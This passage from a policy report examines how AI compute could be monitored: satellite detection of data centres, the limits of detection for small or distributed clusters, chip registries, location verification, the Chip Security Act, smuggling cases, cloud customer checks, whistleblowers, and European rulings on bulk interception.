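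Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, gives a much lower figure, saying that Epoch AI had identified the sites of 15 per cent of the world's AI chips. This figure appears to date from the launch of Epoch AI's database in November 2025, when it covered 13 sites, all in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put their capacity at about 2.5 million H100-equivalents out of some 15 million worldwide, which it gave as roughly 15 per cent. A statement on Epoch AI's website, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, also dated the 15 per cent to November 2025 and described it as a share of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten seem to have applied this older share to a newer count of chips.

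Coverage then grew as Epoch AI added sites, reaching 44 per cent across 86 sites by September 2026, according to its *AI data centers*. The small research group roughly tripled its coverage in under a year using news reports, permits and commercial images. An intelligence agency with its own satellites could presumably do better.

The remaining 54 per cent is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It knows it misses many data centres below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of compute. Amazon's standard design is also harder to identify because it has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips produce more heat.

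The 46 per cent measures how much an outsider can learn when nobody is trying very hard to prevent it. The companies in the database mostly announced their sites, applied for permits or built where reporters could see them, so the figure doesn't show how well the method would work against someone who was hiding.

Finding a site also does not reveal what its computers are being used for. Epoch AI counts buildings with a common owner or operator as one data centre if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometres, whether or not a network links them. The database therefore cannot show that five sites far from one another are training one model. Cloud companies rent much of their hardware to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and often keep secret which customer uses which site.

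### Ajman, Memphis and Horinger

The Federation of American Scientists tested what images can add to companies' statements. One of its two case studies was a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before showed disturbed earth and the outline of the site. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and in August the frame still did not cover the eastern end. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the images gave a better idea of progress than the press release. The company had originally promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 for the first phase, a date consistent with the images.

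The other case was Colossus, xAI's first large data centre in Memphis. The local utility had marked two substations on a satellite image and stated their capacities, 8 and 150 megawatts. A later image showed a third substation about the size of the larger one, so the study inferred another 150 megawatts, which matched the additional power the utility had announced it expected to supply. Estimates from the cooling equipment were far less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300.

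The study also reports that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Memphis, but photographs in April 2025 showed 35. xAI began to remove the extra turbines after residents complained, and an image from October showed 12. The April photographs were taken from an aeroplane hired for the purpose, but the turbines could also have been counted in satellite images.

The federation concludes that images are better for following construction at a known site than for finding one or watching it operate. It doubts that analysts could spot even a very large data centre without knowing where to look, since the buildings can look so ordinary. Epoch AI's discovery in Mississippi fits this, as the analysts already knew which county to search. Clouds can block the view, and recent high-resolution images cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each, though both obstacles would matter less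 to a government.

Neither case involved a state that might have strong reasons to conceal its hardware. The closest public example is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power. Its analysts followed the construction from October 2023, when clearing of the land began, and worked out when each building started up:

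- In June 2025, coloured streaks on the cooling fans in an image showed that they were turning at the first building.
- In March 2026, water vapour hung above some of the first building's cooling towers. There was none over the next building, which still had a crane above it.
- By May 2026 the fans were turning there too, and cars stood outside.
- By August a third building was running, which almost doubled the site's compute.

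The images also let the analysts exclude one of the campus's three zones, which lacked enough cooling for AI. They needed no permission from Huawei or the Chinese government for any of this, just as the dishes at Yakima had collected calls without any help from the people on them.

The estimate still depends on information that was not in the images. Epoch AI drew on company disclosures and a reported rack occupancy of about 76 per cent, and it inferred the types of chip. On 6 November 2026 it lowered its estimate from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Huawei's chips are less efficient, so Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.2 at Omaha. An analyst who assumed that Horinger used Google's chips would have estimated about 140,000 H100-equivalents.

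### Ten gigawatts over 23 sites

Large companies might still become harder to monitor if they gave up giant campuses. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* tests whether they could by designing a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times as large as xAI's Grok 4 run. It would last 100 days and draw ten gigawatts of power. Although the title says "decentralized", a single company would run the whole system, so this is distributed training.

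No American utility could easily supply ten gigawatts in one place, so Epoch AI looked for gas power stations that are idle much of the time. It found 23 in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Its design puts a data centre beside each station and connects them with a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre-optic cable.

The sites would exchange results after every training step, as in conventional training. A step takes about five seconds, and Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for the exchange, so that the run would last at most 5 per cent longer. The model in the example has 72 trillion parameters of 16 bits each, so about 1.15 petabits (1.15 million gigabits) would pass along each link at every step. A connection of 6 petabits per second would carry this in about 190 milliseconds, and the signal's journey round the ring would add 24 milliseconds.

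Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. But Epoch AI estimates that the network's fibre would cost $290 million and its switches $120 million, together less than 1 per cent of the cost of constructing the data centres.

The run would technically be dispersed but still very easy to see. The sites would average 435 megawatts, and the smallest would be larger than Horinger is today. Each would need a substation, cooling equipment and an agreement with a utility, and the company would need permits to dig trenches across several states. Finding one site would also make it easier to find others, since the cable leads from each to the next.

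The need for new cable is the weakest part of this argument, because it assumes that the sites exchange results at every step. If they exchanged results every 500 steps, as in DiLoCo, and spent the same share of the time communicating, each link would need about 12 terabits per second, and the MAREA cable can carry 200. Nobody has tried this with a model of 72 trillion parameters, but existing links were enough for Google's smaller run across four American regions. New fibre construction is therefore good evidence of a distributed run, but its absence is only weak evidence against one. The sites would be just as large with either method.

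Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses for as long as they can get the power. One site is simpler to run, has fewer connections that can fail, and would suit any future method that needs more communication. Still, companies have good reasons to spread out, since requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities worry about building for one huge customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI thinks companies will turn to distributed training for clusters above ten gigawatts, with hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts at each location.

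So far the biggest sites have kept growing. Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 and is now about 950 megawatts, at Colossus 2. It also found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, because the chips have improved as well.

A company could in principle divide the same ten gigawatts among a thousand sites of ten megawatts each. Epoch AI mentions using more than a thousand sites only in a footnote, where it says that this would need different communication methods and that such small data centres would offer little advantage, "except perhaps for concealing them".

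### Where detection from above runs out

Ten megawatts is also roughly the lower limit for reliable satellite detection, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who equate it with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They attribute the limit to cooling equipment. A site of that size fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building looks unusual.

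At a tenth of the size, the building needs only air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At a hundredth of the size, or 100 H100-equivalents, the hardware fits in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units of the kind found in 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Images taken from aircraft give a closer view than satellite images, but they show the same ordinary equipment.

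Electricity records have a similar limit. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. Below that size, a data centre's steady demand resembles that of millions of businesses with refrigerators or equipment that runs all night. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think that finding hidden sites becomes intractable as the threshold falls, because each site's electricity use is less distinctive and there are many more other buildings to rule out.

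The 10-megawatt figure rests on only one piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four, with capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. Heat-sensing satellites could help, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests trying images from HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can distinguish areas of heat 3.5 metres across.

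Even if the true limit were several times lower, it would be far above some proposed rules. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the limits on processing speed in other proposals, including *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second for one H100, they compare with the detection limit as follows:

| Proposed limit | Approximate H100-equivalents | Compared with the 10,000 that satellites reliably find |
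|---|---|---|
| Aguirre: prohibition above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 100,000 | 10 times larger |
| Miotti and colleagues: prohibition above 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | About the same |
| Aguirre: licence above 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 10 times smaller |
| Miotti and colleagues: licence above 10¹⁷ | 100 | 100 times smaller |
| Scher and colleagues: registration above 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 625 times smaller |

Satellites could help enforce the two prohibitions, but they would be almost useless against unregistered clusters of 17 chips, because each cluster draws only about as much power as 17 electric kettles on a low setting. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, compared with about two years for a 17-chip cluster. The larger site would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ in 12 days and California's 10²⁶ in about four months.

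The detection limit depends on heat, so the amount of compute that can go undetected also rises over time as each megawatt supports more computing power. Ten megawatts supports about 14,000 H100-equivalents in Omaha's third building and, if Epoch AI's projection is right, will support about 50,000 in the fifth.

Low-communication training makes monitoring harder by letting a developer combine several such sites. Ten sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each would need about two months to perform as many operations as Grok 4's training took, or closer to three after allowing for the loss of efficiency that Epoch AI calculated for eight sites. So a run that was at the frontier in 2025 could now, in theory, escape detection by satellite, although the largest runs of 2026 would need many more sites.

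Dispersal creates one trace that a single site lacks, because some of the traffic between chips has to leave the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think signals intelligence would reveal little about an ordinary data centre, where that heavy traffic stays inside. Encryption would hide the content of a dispersed run's traffic, but someone with access to the cables might still notice large, regular exchanges between the same few places. Low-communication methods make those exchanges smaller and less frequent, and no published test shows whether a monitor could pick them out.

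All these estimates assume that the owner has not disguised the buildings. A state could put the hardware underground, generate its own electricity or use a large factory, where cooling equipment would look normal. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state takes such measures, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Sensors that pick up vibrations from pumps and fans might confirm a suspicion about an underground site, but somebody would have to place them nearby, and damping the vibrations could defeat them.

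Heim and Pilz's argument about ownership is stronger than the one about size. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, ten sites of ten megawatts would cost about $3 billion, and their owner would have to obtain the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Few organisations could do that, and even fewer could do it without leaving a record of the purchase. But the roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot account for would be enough to equip several such groups of sites.

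## The case that monitoring can move to chips, companies and people

A site with 100 H100-equivalents may look like any other small building from above, but somebody still had to make, sell, install and pay for its chips. People who think monitoring can survive dispersal want to gather evidence at each of those steps. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected distributed training to let many data centres act as one, and concluded that tracking chips would be more reliable than looking for secret buildings. Once a monitor has recorded a chip at the factory, the owner has to account for it whether it goes to a large campus or a rented office.

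Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification for computing that uses thousands of chips for months. One layer relies on security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. They think each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself. They mention satellite images only as a less robust supplement to the six. Co-author Lennart Heim's confidence that frontier training will stay visible also rests largely on company records.

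### Three tasks and a falling threshold

Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into three tasks: keeping already monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. It then examines how each task changes as the compute threshold falls and a violation takes fewer chips.

They expect that monitors can keep known chips within the rules at any threshold, because the monitoring applies to each chip individually. A power meter on a server works equally well whether a violation takes 100,000 chips or 100. If monitors cannot tell what some chips are doing, they can have them switched off, which is simple when the chips are in a known building with a single power supply. A lower threshold does raise the cost of monitoring, because it brings more owners under the rules.

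Tracking new chips also remains feasible, in their view, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A rule that every new chip must go straight to a monitored site works the same way for small buyers and large ones, although a thief would need to steal fewer chips. As a last resort, governments could halt production. Secret factories might one day make simpler chips good enough for a violation, but a factory would be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

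Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to become intractable, for the same reasons that limit satellite detection. But tracking new chips successfully would make this much less of a problem. If no new chips escaped monitoring, the hidden stock could not grow, and monitors would have to search for it only once, at the start of an agreement. The hidden chips would also become more outdated with each new generation.

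Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips, not the consumer graphics cards that did most of the computing for Pluralis-8B. They also assess only what is technically possible, and accept that law, commerce or national sovereignty may obstruct monitoring before technical limits do.

Scher and colleagues rate individual measures by the size of cluster they could help to find. The table gives their ratings for one government checking another, with the time each cluster would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level their treaty draft prohibits:

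| | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | 2 years |
| Deadline for registration | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Year 2 |
| Sales and supply-chain records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Black-market monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
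| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Tracking through chip firmware | – | – | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat useful | – | – |
| Electricity use | Very useful | – | – | – |

In the ratings by Scher and colleagues, electricity data stop being useful at 1,000 H100-equivalents and images at 100, while records and people remain useful down to 16. The ratings are judgements rather than test results, and some are hard to reconcile. For clusters of 16, they rate sales records as very useful to a foreign government but only somewhat useful to the domestic authorities, who would have fuller access to them.

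The registration deadlines follow from the times in the row above. A cluster of 100 chips would need about four months to break the prohibition by itself, so its registration can safely wait until day 100. Low-communication training weakens that reasoning, because ten such clusters working together would need only about 12 days, plus some time for lost efficiency.

### Recording chips from the factory onwards

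A chip registry lists who holds each chip, from manufacture to disposal. The manufacturer enters the chip, each seller reports the buyer, and the owner reports where the chip is and when it moves. Scher and Thiergart thought a registry could be ready in less than a year. They counted fewer than 20 factories worldwide that make the most advanced chips, so recording new chips would be fairly easy.

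Chips already in use are harder to register, because nobody has tracked them centrally. Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare their clusters and would then compare the declarations with several years of sales records. These would come from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. A company that had bought 5,000 chips but declared only 3,000 would have to account for the rest. They argue that even secret government projects have probably bought their chips through channels that left a record.

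Owners could keep their chips and keep using them for permitted work. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would mostly stay where they are and admit monitors. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would move into shared, secure buildings, and governments might offer owners cheap electricity or buy the chips outright. Requiring these moves by law would reverse dispersal, at least for owners who complied.

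The records become less reliable with each resale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate banking committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers containing Nvidia chips to China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he said the problem arose after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers and those companies had supplied data centres and cloud providers. A registry would need reports from all of these companies, some of which have good reasons to lie.

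### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification lets monitors check a registry without visiting every site. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, trusted servers around the world exchange signals with a chip and measure how long its replies take. The chip signs each reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, so that the server can identify which chip answered.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second. The reply time therefore sets a maximum distance:

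maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's round trip. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres from the server. The real distance is usually much shorter, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and the equipment along the way adds delays. Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is but not nearer, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is in the area, while a slow one proves very little about where it is.

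Suppose the server is in Singapore. No part of the Chinese mainland lies within 1,500 kilometres, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not there. But Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Bangkok are all within that distance, and narrowing the area down would require replies to other servers. The method is precise enough to enforce many export controls, but not to direct an inspector to the right building. Scher and Thiergart see this imprecision as an advantage in negotiations, because an owner would have to reveal only a chip's general location.

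The method's main weakness is that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that it would withstand an attack by a capable state. They wrote in November 2024 that secure on-chip mechanisms were at least two years away.

Those two years have now passed. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Dorsey (2026) reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for a law requiring location checks, also says that working prototypes exist on that chip. The prototypes are good evidence that timing checks work on hardware already in use. They don't show whether the key is safe from a government that physically holds the chip, which would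 be much harder to defend against than a smuggler.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia announced its own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers use it to track their chips' performance across data centres, and it can indicate which country the chips are in. Parameter, an investor website, describes it as a voluntary program that runs on the customer's computers and works out the chips' location from network and system data. At first Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). By the December hearing, Huang was presenting it to senators as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, though he added that some customers and countries might not accept it. The customers who refuse are likely to include the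 ones monitors most want to check.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for chip exports. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. One sponsor, Illinois Democrat Bill Foster, is a physicist who once designed computer chips. Reuters reported that he originally wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill is milder. CSIS, another Washington think tank, notes in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that the draft avoids mandatory kill switches, delays more intrusive measures until after a feasibility study, and excludes consumer hardware.

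The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its central provision, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Timed location checks would qualify, as would periodic audits at the customer's site. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that statements from the companies themselves would also count. Because the department would choose among these options, the law could produce a worldwide system of location checks or little more than extra paperwork.

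The bill leaves a wider gap in monitoring AI development, because it covers only chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. It would not cover chips in American data centres or, apparently, chips that were already overseas and stayed with their owners.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Companies that specialise in tracking sensitive shipments, which have their own interest in the bill, have endorsed it (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*).

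In mid-November 2026 the act was one of three chip-security bills that Congress was considering adding to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. Rehman expected the final text in December.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggling shows how much hardware can escape controls that are weakly enforced. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The wide range reflects how little people outside the trade know about it.

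The known prosecutions involve large quantities. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to their part in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026, the department charged three people with illegally moving American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of American reporting by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

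Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, $160 million would buy about 5,000 H100s and $2.5 billion about 80,000, roughly the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. The actual chip counts would differ because the goods included other equipment, and no court has yet tested the $2.5 billion figure. If both counts are about right, the two cases would account for most of the lowest smuggling estimate but less than a tenth of the highest.

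Investigations can also take years. The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and Nvidia customer, in 2024. The government put it on a trade blacklist in late November 2026 over concerns that it helps transfer Nvidia chips illegally to China, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026). Bloomberg had found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need American permission to be shipped to China, had reached a Chinese data centre with ties to Megaspeed. As of 1 December, no charges were public, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

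A training run can finish in a fraction of the time this investigation has taken. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has very limited resources for following chips through many countries and companies. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says stopping smuggling is almost impossible under those conditions. Supporters like automatic location checks partly because the checks would show the bureau where to look.

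### Checking customers who rent

A location check would not catch a customer who uses the chips from another country. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could all pass a location check. When another senator asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang replied that their users were not his customers and that knowing the end user was "a real problem for the world".

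The cloud company is in a much better position to know. Banks already have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and several proposals would give cloud companies similar duties. The company would check who a customer is and who owns it, record how many chips the customer used and for how long, and report any total above a set level. It already needs most of these records for billing. These checks work on any chip, old or new, and don't require anyone to read the customer's data.

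Their main weakness is that each company sees only its own part of the work. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, for example, would reach the European threshold in about 12 days. If a developer rented 1,000 from each of ten companies, each company would see a fairly ordinary customer whose chips alone would take almost four months to reach it. Only somebody who could combine the ten records would notice the run. Kryś and colleagues describe this as compute structuring, and it makes a shared reporting system more important than the quality of any single company's checks.

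Even a shared system would depend on customers being honest about who they are and on companies being willing to report. Customers can rent through shell companies, and a provider in a country outside the system might attract business by not checking identities. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared included customer checks.

### Inspectors, payments and whistleblowers

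Inspectors can check a declared site with very simple equipment. In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, they would visit the site and look for a random sample of the chips in the registry. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is about:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips at a site are missing, checking a sample of 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of noticing. The sample hardly needs to grow with the site, so a huge data centre takes little more checking than a medium-sized one. But a thousand small sites would need a thousand visits. Inspection therefore becomes more expensive as hardware disperses, which is a large part of the reason for moving small clusters into shared buildings.

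Inspections could begin as soon as governments agreed to them. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras and controls at the exits to stop people removing chips between visits, and they cite nuclear treaties as a precedent. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that the Chip Security Act provides only for "periodic" audits. Owners who know when inspectors are coming have time to prepare, so she proposes random visits or very short notice.

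Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart would limit the data that can leave a group of chips. A group might have 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a finished model's text output but not the traffic of conventional distributed training. They thought the limit would need only minor changes to existing technology. Low-communication training methods have since reduced the traffic required, so the limit would now have to be much tighter.

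Financial intelligence could help inspectors find undeclared sites. At the 2025 price, 10,000 H100s cost more than $300 million, and a payment of that size passes through banks that keep records. American authorities have asked banks since 2022 to report transactions that suggest evasion of export controls, so part of the system already exists. But 16 H100s cost no more than many small businesses spend on machinery, and a government can pay from a secret budget. Only two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include financial intelligence.

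Baker and colleagues say whistleblower programmes are among the measures closest to being ready, because they need no new technology. They give staff a safe way to report violations, protect them from retaliation and may reward them. Researchers, technicians, equipment suppliers and cooling installers can all notice that something is wrong. Much of what the public knows about ECHELON and the cable programmes likewise came from insiders such as Margaret Newsham, Mark Klein and Edward Snowden.

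The formula for sampling chips can also roughly estimate how the chance of a report rises with the number of people who know about a violation. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, 20 people give an 18 per cent chance of at least one report, and 200 people give 87 per cent. A small site has few staff, so a report is less likely. A run across a hundred small sites might need more people in total than a single campus, although many of them need not know what the chips are for. The formula also assumes that people decide independently, whereas a state would choose loyal staff and frighten the rest. Baker and colleagues therefore call the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear.

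In the United States, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act aimed to bring this approach to export controls. Under the version senators introduced in April 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security would pay people who report chip smuggling a share of the resulting fines. These rewards could help most with small shipments, which leave the fewest other traces.

### Chips already sold

Millions of AI chips are in use without the security features that monitors would like. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, and even a known owner may not have said where its chips are. The measures differ greatly in how well they suit this existing stock:

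| Measure | Can it cover chips already sold? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Yes, through declarations and sales records | Under a year |
| Inspections | Yes, at sites that inspectors know about | Available now, given access |
| Whistleblowing and interviews | Yes | Available now |
| Cloud customer checks | Yes, for rented chips | Companies already hold most of the records |
| Location checks by software | Yes, if the owner installs the program | Prototypes on H100s |
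| Devices that monitor network traffic or power use | Yes, with access to the site | Need more research |
| Separate security processor in a tamper-proof case | Yes, with temporary access to each chip | One to two years to develop and one to produce and fit, as estimated in 2024 |
| Security features designed into new chips | No | At least two years, as estimated in 2024 |

The most ambitious way to upgrade old hardware is to add a separate security processor beside the AI chip, in a case designed to reveal or resist tampering. In one version, an attempt to open the case would destroy the chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop the processor faster than a new AI chip because it can be much simpler. Each side would still need assurance that the other had not built in a secret weakness.

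Manufacturers could add simpler tracking through an ordinary firmware update, which changes the basic software on a chip. Scher and colleagues suggest combining it with security fixes that owners want. They expect it to help mainly with monitoring individuals and companies, not secret state projects, because owners could still decline the update.

Most of these measures, including inspections and tamper-proof cases, work only once monitors have found the chips. Sales records, black-market investigations and whistleblowers can lead to hidden chips, but the unregistered stock is still the hardest problem for this view. Its share of the total should shrink as companies install new chips, but Scher and Thiergart say these would take more than a year to replace a large part of the world's existing capacity. The thresholds in the treaty draft are also so low that even a small unregistered stock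 could matter.

### States that refuse

Much of this monitoring depends on governments' consent. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support among the major powers, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A hostile government could keep inspectors out, forbid foreign tracking software and punish whistleblowers.

A country that refuses monitoring faces some consequences. Baker and colleagues note that other countries could treat a failure to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The few companies that make advanced chips could also stop supplying a country that kept inspectors out. China's access to American chips already depends on licences, and smuggling has weakened that control but not made it worthless.

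The threat is weaker against a country that makes its own chips. Huawei's hardware at Horinger does not appear in Nvidia's sales records, and no American tracking law would put a location check on it. Scher and colleagues would include Huawei in their supply-chain checks, but those checks would need the Chinese government's agreement. Without it, foreign governments would have to rely on spies, intercepted communications, defectors and satellite images, which are reliable only for large sites.

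## The case against extending monitoring to dispersed hardware

Some people would want monitoring to stop well short of small offices and spare rooms, even if monitors could track every chip there. They fear that as hardware spreads, monitors will have to examine more and more people who have done nothing wrong. They also expect governments to keep the monitoring powers after the original reason for them has gone. The history of interception gives some support to both fears.

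An early British interception power had few limits. Wright, a researcher whose report helped start the European Parliament's investigation of ECHELON, says that one permanent warrant signed in 1967 allowed GCHQ to intercept all overseas telegrams. In *The ECHELON Trail* (2005), he adds that British telephone tapping grew mainly in the 1960s, before international terrorism, the usual justification in the 1980s, was a major problem. Wright is hardly neutral, since police arrested him in 1977 after he photographed a microwave mast for Duncan Campbell. His tapping figures also come from published warrants, which leave out GCHQ's.

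After the September 11 attacks, President Bush secretly authorised collection that led to the 2008 US law on cable access. Congress widened the law's reach in 2024.

### What the European Parliament asked for in 2001

The European Parliament (2001) adopted its resolution on ECHELON by more than two to one on 5 September, six days before the 9/11 attacks. It accepted that states may intercept communications to protect national security. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, requires interception to have a basis in accessible law and to be proportionate to the threat. Usefulness alone does not justify interception, and a system that intercepted messages permanently and at random would violate the Convention.

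Parliament asked every member state to put its intelligence services under parliamentary and legal supervision, which some had not yet done. It wanted all Europeans to have the same protection, because agencies mostly intercepted foreigners and national laws often protected foreigners less. It also asked Britain and Germany to allow further American interception on their soil only if it met the Convention's standards, since a government could otherwise avoid its own obligations by letting an ally intercept communications instead.

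The resolution also encouraged people to protect themselves. It called for European encryption software with published code, so that anyone could check it for backdoors (hidden ways in). It also asked EU institutions to encrypt their e-mails routinely until encryption became the norm.

Yet Parliament wanted interception to continue, and it asked member states to pool their interception resources against terrorism, nuclear proliferation and drug trafficking. The news service Agence Europe headlined its report *Parliament calls for a European surveillance system to be set up* (2001).

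The resolution was not binding. Sweden and Britain began large cable-interception programmes over the next ten years, and most internet traffic stayed unencrypted until after Snowden's disclosures.

### The 2021 rulings

The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments do bind governments, ruled on the British and Swedish interception systems on 25 May 2021. Journalists and campaign groups brought the British case, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). A Stockholm foundation that takes rights cases to court brought the Swedish one, *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021).

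In both cases the court held that bulk interception does not by itself violate the Convention. States face threats from international networks that use the internet and know how to avoid detection, so they may decide that they need it. But the court found that both systems lacked adequate safeguards. Its summaries, *UK surveillance regime* (2021) and *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse* (2021), give the main findings:

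| | United Kingdom | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Vote that bulk interception rules violated Article 8 | Unanimous | 15 to 2 |
| First defect | A minister approved the warrants, not an independent body | No clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data |
| Second defect | Warrant applications did not list the categories of search terms | No duty to consider people's privacy before sending material to foreign partners |
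| Third defect | Search terms linked to a person, such as an e-mail address, needed no prior internal approval | No effective review after the interception |
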